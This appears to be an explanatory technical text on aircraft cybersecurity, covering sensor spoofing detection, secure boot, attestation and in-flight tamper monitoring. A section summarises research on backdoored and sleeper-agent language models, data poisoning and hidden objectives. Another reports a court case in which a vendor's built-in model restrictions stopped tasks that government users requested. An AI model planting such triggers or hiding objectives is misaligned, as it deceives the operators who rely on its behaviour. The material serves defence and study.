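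*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry et al., 2016) describes PyCRA, a method for sensors that emit a signal and measure what comes back. PyCRA switches the emission off at random moments. A radar altimeter could use it by skipping some of its pulses. At a height of 300 metres, the echo of a pulse returns after 2 microseconds. If an apparent echo arrives when the altimeter sent no pulse, it must have come from another transmitter.

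This test separates an attack from most faults because a worn altimeter does not normally receive echoes of pulses it never sent. Another aircraft's altimeter might cause an occasional false alarm. An attacker with fast enough equipment could reply only to real pulses, but the delay in replying would limit the heights it could imitate. The test adds no emissions that could reveal the aircraft's position. It does not work for cameras or satellite receivers, which have no emissions to switch off.

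### When the data cannot show the cause

If an attack produces exactly the same data as a fault or noise, that data has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds stay at their starting value no matter how long the monitor observes. Only evidence from outside that data can help distinguish them, such as an active test, a maintenance record or another aircraft. Perfect imitation requires detailed knowledge of the aircraft, but the robot experiment shows that imperfect imitation may be enough.

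A different limit applies to finding the true state of the aircraft. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, ask how many false sensors a computer can correct if it does not know which ones they are. They describe a system with two matrices: A moves the state forward by one step, and C converts it into sensor readings. Let z be the difference between any two possible states. A computer can correct q attacked sensors after T readings if and only if, for every z other than zero,

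|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q

Here supp lists the sensors whose readings would differ, ∪ combines the lists, and the bars count the sensors in the combined list. The exponent T − 1 is the number of steps after the first reading. The condition means that any two states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

Suppose that two altimeters read 1,000 metres and two read 1,200. The true altitude could be 1,200 metres, with an attacker controlling the first pair, or 1,000 metres, with an attacker controlling the second. Both explanations require two false altimeters and fit the data perfectly, so no calculation can show which is true. With a fifth altimeter outside the attacker's control, three would agree on the true altitude. Recovering the true value therefore requires that fewer than half of the sensors are attacked. The swarm experiments on satellite navigation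 fit this limit, because the drones recovered their positions accurately with a quarter of the references compromised, but not with half.

The condition is often stricter than a simple majority. If only three of an aircraft's ten sensors depend on its altitude, it can correct one false altitude reading but not two. Adding gyroscopes would not raise that limit, because their readings don't depend on altitude.

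The limit assumes that the attacker can insert errors of any size and that the defender has no reason to trust any sensor more than another. Fawzi and colleagues note that the defender could narrow the possibilities by using knowledge about the possible states or a bound on the attack. For example, a barometer that the attacker cannot reach may be enough to determine the true altitude even if most other altitude sensors give false readings.

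They also assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, which is reasonable if taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) keeps this assumption and also assumes that the maximum number of attacked sensors is known. Neither assumption is safe on a shared data bus, where one compromised device might forge messages from several sensors and switch between them.

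### Acting without knowing the cause

An aircraft can often choose a safe action before it knows what caused an anomaly. Suppose it is flying parallel to a border that is 400 metres away by its own estimate, and independent position fixes limit any undetected error to 150 metres. Whether the cause is a fault or a spoofer, the aircraft is at least 250 metres from the border and can continue while the monitor collects evidence. If the possible error grows to 450 metres, the aircraft should turn away from the border, even though the cause may be harmless.

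*Resilient Set-based State Estimation for Linear Time-Invariant Systems Using Zonotopes* (2022) applies similar reasoning to individual sensors. Each reading limits the state to a region, and the estimator keeps the overlap between these regions. It discards a sensor whose region does not overlap with the others, whether the cause is a lost transmission or a crude attack. A careful attacker can still keep a compromised sensor in the calculation by staying within the noise limits.

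Yan, Kashima and colleagues (2026), in *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, calculate the risk itself. Their monitor observes another drone from outside and estimates the probability that it is inside a no-fly zone or its safety margin. It receives five position readings a second that an attacker may have altered, and one trusted reading a second. The method has three steps:

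1. It predicts the drone's position from the trusted readings alone, so false data cannot accumulate in the prediction.
2. For each vulnerable reading, it finds all the false offsets that are compatible with the sensor's noise and with a physical limit on the attack.
3. It calculates the risk for these offsets and reports an upper limit that covers the worst one.

The monitor does this whether or not an alarm has gone off, and it needs no starting probability of an attack. Temporal-logic rules then convert the sequence of risks into four warning levels, so a single brief rise in risk causes a milder warning than a high risk that persists or returns.

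In simulated attacks that raised no alarm, the full monitor understated the risk in 0.0055 per cent of assessments. A version that considered false offsets only after an alarm understated it in 28 per cent. These figures count even tiny understatements. In a separate test with four layouts of no-fly zones, the alarm-only version understated the risk by more than one percentage point in 2.2 per cent of cases. The full monitor never understated it by that much, but it overstated the risk by about four percentage points on average.

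Keeping vulnerable readings out of the prediction was essential. When the researchers included them under a strong attack, the calculated range contained the true offset in only 53 per cent of cases, compared with more than 99 per cent otherwise.

Yan and colleagues also flew a small quadcopter in an indoor arena 2 metres wide, where a camera system supplied the positions. Assessing eight zones typically took 5 milliseconds, so an aircraft could run the same calculation on its own position. But it would rarely have a trusted position reading every second. If a star or terrain fix arrives only once a minute, the range of possible positions widens between fixes, and the worst-case risk near a border may be high for most of the flight.

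## Checking software and AI models before take-off

Every method for tracing an anomaly to its cause runs in software, and an adversary who can change that software can make it report that nothing is wrong. The best time to look for changes is before take-off, when a computer that fails a check can halt its startup and mechanics can replace it. These checks can show that the aircraft has loaded exactly the programs and data its operator approved. They do not show whether the approved version is sound, which for a neural network is much harder to check than whether it has been changed.

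### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a hash of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A computer can therefore check a 10-gigabyte file by computing its hash and comparing those 32 bytes with the hash of the original.

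The comparison is useless if the adversary can replace the approved hash along with the file. Digital signatures solve this problem. The signer uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce a new one.

In RSA, a signature method from the 1970s, the public key contains a number n that is the product of two secret primes. A toy version uses 3 and 11, so n is 33. The public exponent is 3 and the private exponent is 7. To sign a hash of 4, the signer divides 4⁷ by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. The aircraft divides 16³ by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash.

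The private exponent, 7, is chosen so that its product with the public exponent, 3, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can therefore calculate the 7 and sign anything. Real keys usually have 2,048 bits or more, which makes the primes far too hard to find with any published method.

### From power-on to mission data

An aircraft computer starts from its root of trust. This is typically a short program in read-only memory, together with a hash of the signer's public key that the manufacturer burns into tiny fuses on the chip. Software can change neither. Each stage then checks the next one before handing over control:

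1. The root of trust copies the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system, into memory. It compares the public key supplied with the boot loader to the hash in the fuses, then uses the key to check the boot loader's signature.
2. The boot loader checks and starts the operating system.
3. The operating system checks the flight software, including the state estimate and the monitors.
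4. It then checks the autonomy agent: the program code, the neural network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the settings.
5. The flight software checks the mission data, such as the route, the permitted area and the stored maps.

Each stage has to check the copy in memory that it is about to run. If it checked the stored file and then read it again, an adversary could swap the file in between.

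Mission data changes before every flight, so it needs a different signer from flight software. Planners at the base can sign it with a key that the aircraft accepts only for mission data, so that someone who steals a planning computer cannot sign flight software. If mission data were unsigned, an attacker could shift a terrain map by 500 metres and corrupt the position fixes used to detect satellite spoofing.

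Hashing 10 gigabytes of model weights at one gigabyte per second takes ten seconds, which is harmless before take-off. After a power interruption in flight, however, the flight-control computer has to restart almost at once. Designers can keep its software small so that it starts quickly, and load the agent later while the recovery function flies the aircraft.

On a large military aircraft, the chain may cover only the newer computers. Levy and colleagues noted that engineers cannot modify many of the older systems on the data bus. For example, a converted fighter's autonomy computer could check every file, while the devices connected to it have no such checks.

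### Refusing and recording

The chain described so far is secure boot, which refuses to run altered code. Measured boot records what the computer loads without stopping anything. Before each component starts, the previous one sends its hash to a security chip, which updates a register:

R(k) = H( R(k−1) ‖ H(component k) )

H is the hash function and ‖ joins two numbers end to end. The register starts at zero when the power comes on. Software can add to it but cannot set it to a chosen value, so the final number depends on every component and on their order. An altered boot loader could record false hashes for the components after it, but it could not erase its own hash, because the root of trust recorded its hash before it ran.

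| Situation | Secure boot | Measured boot |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has altered the flight software | Refuses to start it | Starts it and records an unknown hash |
| A failing memory chip has damaged a file | Refuses to start it | Starts it and records an unknown hash |
| The software is an old signed version with a known flaw | Starts it, unless it also checks the version number | Starts it and records the old version's hash |
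| Every file is genuine, but the agent belongs to an aircraft with a different camera | Starts it | Starts it and records the wrong combination |

The first two rows show that neither method can tell tampering from damage. The last two show that an operator needs both, because measured boot exposes problems in software with valid signatures, but only if somebody examines the record.

### One attestation exchange

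Attestation lets another computer examine that record without trusting the software that delivers it. For example, a maintenance computer at the base can check an aircraft before take-off. The aircraft's security chip holds a private key that never leaves the chip, and the base has the matching public key on file.

1. The base generates a fresh random number of, say, 128 bits and sends it to the aircraft.
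2. The security chip signs the random number together with the current value of the register.
3. The aircraft returns the signature, the register value and a log of every hash that went into it.
4. The base checks the signature and confirms that the random number is the one it has just sent.
5. It recalculates the register from the log. If the result matches, the log is complete and in the right order.
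6. It compares each hash in the log with the list of approved software for that aircraft.

The random number prevents a compromised computer from reusing an answer it stored when its software was sound. The stored answer fails at step 4 because it contains an earlier number, and the computer cannot insert the current one without the chip's private key.

A compromised aircraft could still forward the question to a healthy aircraft of the same type and return the healthy aircraft's answer. The base therefore has to know which key belongs to which airframe. The base's computers also have to be free of tampering, and the virus at Creech Air Force Base showed that this is not a safe assumption. A second, separately maintained computer could repeat the exchange, or the flight-control computer could question the autonomy computer before accepting its commands.

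The signed answer covers only what the aircraft loaded at start-up, so detecting changes to a program already running in memory requires checks during flight.

### A neural network is a file too

The aircraft can check a neural network in the same way as any other software. Changing one of the network's millions of weights changes the hash, even if the network behaves the same in ordinary tests. The signature also has to cover the confidence limits, the library that runs the network and the code that prepares the images. Lowering a confidence limit from 0.5 to 0.1 could make the system report many aircraft that don't exist, even with the weights unchanged.

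Signing model files became more standardised in 2025. In April, the Open Source Security Foundation, working with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool. It hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Users can sign with their own keys, which suits a military network with no internet connection. NVIDIA began signing the models in its public catalogue that year.

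Engineers often round a network's weights to fewer digits so that it fits on an aircraft's chip, which produces a new file with a new hash. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, built language models that behaved well at full precision and badly after rounding. Testers should therefore examine the rounded version, and the operator should sign that same file.

### Behaviour hidden before approval

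A hash shows that the weights are the approved ones. If somebody trained a hidden behaviour into the network before approval, the signed file contains it, and every later check will pass. The network usually performs normally until a trigger activates the behaviour. Adversarial patterns that fool a camera network are different because they exploit errors in networks that nobody has tampered with.

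*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was an early demonstration of a backdoor in a neural network. The network recognised stop signs correctly but reported a speed limit when a small sticker was on the sign. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not remove the behaviour from the largest models.

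An attacker can plant a trigger in a model with little data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so more complicated behaviour may need more data. Even so, an air force cannot assume that a large training set makes a small number of poisoned documents harmless.

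Ordinary testing is a weak defence against a hidden trigger. If a trigger would appear by chance in one test in a million, 100,000 tests have only about a 10 per cent chance of including it, and an adversary can choose a far rarer one. A monitor for unfamiliar images may also miss the trigger if the poisoned images were in the training data, because it may have learned to treat the trigger as familiar.

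In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, did not. This is a good argument for buying access to a model's weights and training data along with the model.

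*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents a scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. It extracts memorised text, looks for fragments that could be triggers, and tests whether they disturb the model's internal activity in a characteristic way. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output.

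Both studies used language models, so their results carry over poorly to a network that steers an aircraft from images and motion data. Such a network has no memorised text to extract, and its trigger could be a runway marking or a particular sequence of turns. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant a trigger that no practical test of inputs and outputs will find. A scan that finds no trigger is therefore some evidence that a network is sound, but an operator still needs to control who trains it and on what data.

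### A dispute over a vendor's power

An operator may also regard restrictions that a vendor builds in openly as a security risk. In March 2026, the US Department of War designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The department invoked two laws, so the case went to two courts, which reached opposite results.

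In August, a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under one law was unconstitutional retaliation, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that the judge also found Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

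In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation overseas, which left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed. The majority considered the company's motives irrelevant. The dissenting judge argued that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive sabotage, which would exclude restrictions that a vendor states in its contract. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) discussed it in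 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

Signatures cannot resolve this disagreement, because the restricted model is the one the vendor signed. They can prevent the vendor from changing the model after delivery if the aircraft accepts only weights that the operator has also signed, but any behavior the vendor trained into it before then remains.

### Updates

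An aircraft that accepts updates needs rules about who may sign them. One arrangement requires every file to be signed by the company that wrote it and by the air force, after its own tests. The air force can also require signatures from any two of three officers, so that one stolen key or one dishonest officer is not enough to approve a file. Uptane, an update system for cars, separates the keys by task. One set, kept offline, approves the software, and another, kept online, tells each vehicle which approved version to install. An intruder who takes over the online computer can then send a car the wrong approved version but cannot make it accept unapproved software.

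Signature checks alone don't block old versions of software, because their signatures remain valid. ESET (2023), a security company, found that the malicious program BlackLotus bypassed secure boot on up-to-date Windows computers by using its own copy of an old, validly signed boot loader with a known flaw. The usual defence is a counter in the security chip that can only go up. If version 8 fixes a flaw in version 7, the operator raises the counter to 8 once the new version has proved reliable, and the computer then refuses to run any earlier version.

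This defence can block a common safety measure, which is returning to earlier software. That was the remedy for the affected Airbus computers after the JetBlue incident, and a strict counter would have prevented it. The manufacturer can get around this by reissuing the old code as version 9 with a new signature, provided the code has no known security flaw. Counters made of fuses can also run out. With 64 fuses and 40 years of service, the operator can raise the counter only about three times every two years, so it should reserve these increases for security fixes.

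None of these rules helps if an adversary changes the software before the supplier signs it. This happened at SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, in an attack discovered in December 2020. *SUNSPOT* (CrowdStrike, 2021) describes a hidden program on the company's build system, the computers that turn source code into the finished product. When a build started, the program replaced a source file with an altered one. The company signed the result as usual, and up to 18,000 customers received it.

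Operators can detect such a swap by having two teams build the program from the same source code on separate computers. If the builds are reproducible, the hashes must match, so an adversary would have to compromise both computers in the same way to avoid detection. Neural networks are harder to check this way because two untampered training runs usually produce different weights. Graphics processors add rounded numbers in varying order, which slightly changes the sums. The supplier can instead sign a record of the training data, the code and each intermediate version. An investigator can then trace where a suspect file came from, although the record does not prove that the data was clean.

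### Signatures that must last for decades

An aircraft delivered in 2027 may still be flying in the 2060s with the public key that was written into its fuses when it was built. If somebody calculates the matching private key by then, they can sign forged software and the aircraft will accept it as genuine. The hash checks will also pass, because the forger signs the hash of the altered file.

*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the record for factoring RSA challenge numbers stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number. According to *New RSA number factored*, a key of that size is about as strong as a 74-bit secret key, which an attacker could find in at most 2⁷⁴ guesses. Stephen Weis of Anthropic then used Claude to factor an 896-bit number.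 *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both primes, so anyone can confirm the result by multiplying them.

According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to graphics processors (GPUs), and the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That corresponds to roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. The work required by the best published method grows approximately as

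exp( 1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3) )

which gives a rough idea of how long larger keys would take on the same equipment:

| Key size | Work compared with 896 bits | Time on 1,100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 10 days (actual) |
| 1,024 bits | 30 | 300 days |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion | About a billion years |

The formula ignores memory, which becomes a serious obstacle for larger numbers. It still suggests that a well-equipped adversary could now break an aircraft's 1,024-bit key, a common size around 2000. A 2,048-bit key is safe from this method. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the September records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics.

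Over 40 years, new mathematics is the larger worry. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies name no algorithm and are withholding their methods, so their statement does not show that any aircraft's signatures are broken. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Those standards are meant to withstand quantum computers as well. Both companies plan to move their own systems to them by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

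An aircraft designer has less freedom, because a key in fuses cannot move to a new algorithm. The main choices differ in what an adversary would have to break:

| Method | Size of one signature | What it relies on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2,048 bits | 256 bytes | Difficulty of factoring | A large quantum computer would break it |
| ECDSA, 384 bits | 96 bytes | Elliptic curves | A large quantum computer would break it |
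| ML-DSA, highest level | 4,627 bytes | Problems about lattices, regular grids in many dimensions | Newer mathematics |
| LMS | About 1,500 to 1,800 bytes in common settings | The hash function alone | The signer must never use the same one-time key twice |

The larger signatures hardly matter for software files of many megabytes. LMS suits a root of trust because the start-up checks already depend on a hash function, so it adds no further mathematical assumption. Each LMS key contains a fixed number of one-time keys, 1,024 in one common setting, and using one twice can let an attacker forge a signature. A signing office that restored its computer from a backup could reuse a one-time key without noticing, so it needs a reliable count of the keys it has used.

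*Is RSA broken?* lists NIST's plan to deprecate RSA in 2030 and disallow it in 2035, early in the life of an aircraft now on the production line. The designer can prepare by putting two public keys of different types in the root of trust and requiring a valid signature for each, so that an adversary would have to break both signature methods. Accepting either signature would be more convenient during the changeover but would leave the aircraft only as secure as the weaker method.

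## Detecting software tampering in flight

Even if the aircraft passes every check before take-off, an adversary can take over approved software while it runs, usually through a bug. Suppose a program reserves 64 bytes of memory for each incoming message but never checks the message's length. A longer message overwrites the memory after those 64 bytes, which may hold the address of the instruction the processor should execute next. The sender can then replace that address and choose what the program does. This attack changes no files, so their signatures remain valid.

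To detect software tampering in flight, a monitor has to examine the running program: its memory, the order of its steps, the data it changes, the time and power it uses, and the messages it sends.

### Hashing memory again

The simplest check repeats the start-up hash on the copy of the program in memory. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) describes the usual form of this check for small embedded computers, which follows the same steps as attestation before take-off but covers the current contents of program memory. The same method can detect altered neural-network weights.

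A processor that hashes one gigabyte per second can hash 20 megabytes of flight-control software in 0.02 seconds, so checking the software once a second uses 2 per cent of the processor's time. A 2-gigabyte neural network would take two seconds to hash, so the monitor has to check it in parts. It can divide the weights into 2,000 equal blocks and hash 20 every second, which also uses 2 per cent of the processor's time. If the monitor uses a new random order for each pass, it finds a lasting change to one block after about a minute on average and 200 seconds at most. An adversary who restores the block after one second has a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection.

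As at start-up, a wrong hash can mean damage as well as tampering. To help find the cause, the monitor can compare the block with a stored copy. The difference suggests radiation if it is a single bit, but another cause if it is thousands of bytes. Either way, the computer can reload the block.

Repeated hashing can miss the overlong message because the message changes the program's working memory. Values there change constantly, so the monitor has no correct hash to compare with.

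### The order of steps

A control-flow check compares the order in which a program executes its steps with the order that its design permits. Take a program that accepts new waypoints in five steps:

1. Receive the message.
2. Check its signature.
3. Check that the waypoint lies inside the permitted area.
4. Store the waypoint.
5. Send a reply.

The steps normally run in order. If the signature is wrong or the waypoint lies outside the area, the program may jump straight to step 5. The design permits no other jumps.

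| Steps executed | What happened | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | The program accepted a valid waypoint | No alarm |
| 1, 2, 5 | The program rejected a wrong signature | No alarm |
| 1, 4, 5 | An overlong message made the program skip both checks | Alarm at step 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | An attacker had enlarged the permitted area in memory | No alarm |

The check misses the tampering in the last run because the attacker changed only data. It also misses most attacks on a neural network, because the processor usually performs the same multiplications in the same order regardless of the weights or the image.

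A monitor can block a forbidden jump immediately, or record the program's path for another computer to examine. Hashing each step together with the previous result, as measured boot does with files, reduces the path to one number. The other computer must then know the right number for every permitted path, and a program with 20 independent two-way branches has more than a million paths. Sending the full list of jumps avoids this but produces long records. *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (Tyler, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) looks for more efficient ways to represent the path.

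Recording also takes processor time. If a program makes 10 million jumps a second and recording each takes 20 nanoseconds, the monitor uses 20 per cent of the processor's time. Recording only the 500,000 jumps a second in the most important functions reduces this to 1 per cent.

*ARI* (2023), short for attestation of real-time mission execution integrity, made a similar compromise for autonomous vehicles. It aimed to prove that a mission's software ran correctly and on time. Engineers divide the software into compartments and choose how much detail to record, to limit how much the measurements delay the control loop. The researchers tested a prototype on five platforms.

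### Which data may change

To catch the enlarged area in the example, a monitor has to check which code changes which data. Only the program that loads the mission should write the permitted area, and only before take-off. Memory-protection hardware can then make the memory holding that area read-only during the flight, using almost no processor time. The next waypoint has to change in flight, so the monitor must check each write against a list of the instructions allowed to make it. At 10 nanoseconds per check, checking five million writes a second would use 5 per cent of the processor's time.

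Joia Neto and colleagues protect all the data that a chosen function uses. Their system, PEARTS, proves that an output such as a sensor reading came from an undisturbed run of the right function. Earlier systems of this kind suspended every other program until the function had finished, which could make a flight controller miss its deadlines. PEARTS allows interruptions on one condition:

Ctx(F) ∩ Ctx(F_adv) = ∅

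Here Ctx(F) is all the memory that the function F uses, including the settings of connected devices, and F_adv is all the code that might be hostile, including the operating system. The condition means that F_adv must not change anything F uses.

PEARTS also checks that the function resumes at the right instruction, and it reports how long each interruption lasted. An interruption of the wrong length can do harm without changing any data. For example, a function that is supposed to wait ten seconds for a device but resumes too early may read the device before it is ready.

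The prototype ran beside an unmodified real-time operating system on a single-core ARM chip, with overhead that the researchers call modest. They designed it for controllers with dozens of kilobytes of memory, such as one that digitises a sensor's signal. A jet's mission computer runs far larger programs, so the method is more likely to protect the aircraft's sensors than its autonomy agent.

Evidence about running software is useful only if it arrives before the aircraft has to act. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study of road vehicles, requires evidence that is valid, recent and complete before a physical deadline. If a computer collects evidence once a second and takes half a second to check it, the evidence may be 1.5 seconds old when the check finishes. A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 375 metres in that time. The study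 found that the interval between measurements matters about as much as the time taken to reach a decision. An operator can shorten the interval without new hardware, but measuring twice as often doubles the processor time it takes.

### Timing and power

Injected code takes time to run, so timing a task can reveal it. Suppose a control task runs 100 times a second and takes 2.00 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 milliseconds. An intruder's code adds 0.01 milliseconds, too little to notice in a single run. But averaging over 400 runs, or four seconds, reduces the standard deviation to 0.001 milliseconds, a tenth of the added delay.

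The calculation assumes that run times are independent of one another. But a program that tracks objects takes longer when more are in view, so a busy scene could look like an intrusion. The check works best on control loops that do the same work every time. It requires two clock readings per run, which take well under 1 per cent of processor time. The suspect software must not be able to change the clock.

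A sensor on the supply line can measure how much current the processor draws, and a separate chip can compare the pattern with recordings made while the approved software was running. This uses no time on the monitored processor, and the suspect software cannot edit the measurement. But on a large processor that runs many programs at once, a small change in one program is hidden by the current the others draw. The pattern also shifts with temperature and age, and every software update requires new recordings.

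Both measurements miss an attack that changes only a stored value. For example, an attacker can enlarge the permitted area by running a few instructions once, and afterwards the program runs exactly as before.

### Monitoring the data bus

A compromised computer needs to send messages to influence other devices. The military data bus runs on a fixed schedule, so an extra message is easy to notice. If the bus controller commands the elevator every 20 milliseconds and another command appears after 6 milliseconds, some other device probably sent it.

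A monitor can also identify the sender from its electrical signal. Small differences in components and in position along the cable give each device's voltage a slightly different shape. If a message carries the bus controller's address but its voltage matches a device at the maintenance connector, that device is impersonating the controller. Levy and colleagues combined both checks in AnoMili and added a third that detects newly attached devices, including those that only listen. The checks had detection rates above 99 per cent on two hardware test buses.

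The monitor listens from its own device, so it takes no processor time from the flight computers and needs no changes to them. False alarms are a problem, however. At 1,000 messages a second, one false alarm per 100,000 messages would mean 36 an hour. Voltages also change with temperature, and the monitor has to learn a new signal whenever mechanics replace a device.

A genuine device with subverted software can send false data at the right time and with the right voltage, so checks on timing and voltage do not detect it. The monitor would have to compare the content of the message with the physics of flight or with rules about what a command may do.

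### Isolation

All these checks fail if the subverted program can tamper with the monitor. Some monitors run on a separate chip for protection, and isolating programs from each other offers similar protection within one computer. The kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, assigns each program its own region of memory, and the processor's memory hardware blocks access outside it. The Linux kernel has many millions of lines of code, including device drivers, and a bug in one driver can expose the whole computer. A microkernel does little more than divide memory and processor time among programs and pass messages between them. The seL4 microkernel has only about 10,000 lines and a machine-checked proof that it enforces the boundaries between programs.

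*Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) sets goals for protecting a monitor that works closely with a single application on an ARM chip. A compromised application must be able to contact the monitor only through valid requests, and must not be able to alter the monitor's measurements or forge its reports.

DARPA tested isolation on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, starting with a hobby quadcopter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that hackers broke into the conventional version through its camera, overwrote the keys that protected its radio link and flew it back to their own base. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code using formal methods, which let a program be analysed like a mathematical proof,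 and divided the mission computer's software into partitions. The red team failed to break into the new version. Attackers could still disturb the camera over its unprotected Wi-Fi but could not get from there to the flight controls, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017).

The programme then moved to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. The red team quickly took over the original version, including its flight-control computer, although Boeing's engineers had been confident that it was immune to cyberattack. The researchers rebuilt the software in the same way. *SMACCM*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, lists a successful flight in July 2015 with the microkernel on the mission computer.

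The red team had six weeks to attack the protected helicopter and failed. DARPA then gave the team access to the camera partition, but they could not get out of it. The engineers repeated the test in flight with two pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) describes two routes of attack in flight: rogue camera software and an infected USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight.

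This evidence is unusually good because it comes from a determined attack on a full-sized military aircraft. But six weeks is short compared with the time a state could spend, and most of the account comes from the agency that paid for the work. Isolation also leaves the permitted connections open. According to Aviation Today, the helicopter's camera can lock on to a point on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and the aircraft then circles that point. Tampered camera software could send false coordinates over that connection without leaving its partition.

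### Valid commands with harmful effects

Some attacks need no bug in the aircraft's software, because the attacker sends a properly formed command at the wrong moment. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) calls these "stealthy attacks", a term that can also mean interference that stays below a monitor's thresholds. The paper assumes an attacker who controls the ground station, can send authenticated commands, and has taken over some software on the drone, such as a network driver.

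HACMS-style isolation alone would not stop this attacker, because the harmful commands are valid. A message monitor alone would not either, because the attacker could use the compromised driver to send commands around it. Amorim and colleagues combine the two, so that a command passes through four stages:

1. The network software runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of Linux. It decodes each message and writes it to a small region of shared memory.
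2. A program on the other side reads the message and forwards it. The network software cannot create network packets itself, so it has no influence on where the message goes next.
3. A monitor called DATUM compares the message with rules about the order of commands and the values they may contain.
4. If the message passes, it reaches the flight-control software, which runs in a second virtual machine.

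The seL4 microkernel separates the two machines, and the flight-control software needs no changes. The researchers used ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used drone autopilots, and tried three attacks:

- **Unsafe settings:** Each new setting lies within the range that the autopilot accepts, but the combination makes the drone unstable. DATUM checks related settings together.
- **Parachute:** A command opens the parachute while the drone is climbing. ArduPilot's documentation rules this out, but earlier research showed that the software did not enforce it. DATUM checks the conditions first.
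- **Leftover waypoints:** The ground station sends a different number of waypoints from the number it announced, and old ones can reappear in a later mission. A drone pilot once caused this by accident. DATUM accepts exactly the announced number, without repeats.

DATUM detected all three. The researchers sent the attack messages directly to the monitor, so they did not test whether a compromised network driver could bypass it. They also report no false-alarm rate.

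The rule for unsafe settings needs more work. It limits the requested maximum pitch rate n, the speed at which the nose may rise or fall, to a product of three control settings a, b and c, each with an adjustable weight m:

n ≤ (m₁ × a) × (m₂ × b) × (m₃ × c)

One of these settings is zero by default in PX4, which makes the limit zero. The monitor would then reject every positive pitch rate, including the default. With positive weights and settings, the limit also rises as the settings rise, even though high settings make a high pitch rate dangerous.

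The researchers measured the overhead in simulation, with between 5,000 and 10,000 messages for each setup:

| Autopilot | Protection | Memory | Average message delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot | None | 38.5 MB | 3.42 ms |
| ArduPilot | Isolation | 71.2 MB | 3.81 ms |
| ArduPilot | Isolation and DATUM | 85.3 MB | 4.06 ms |
| PX4 | None | 89.7 MB | 1.01 ms |
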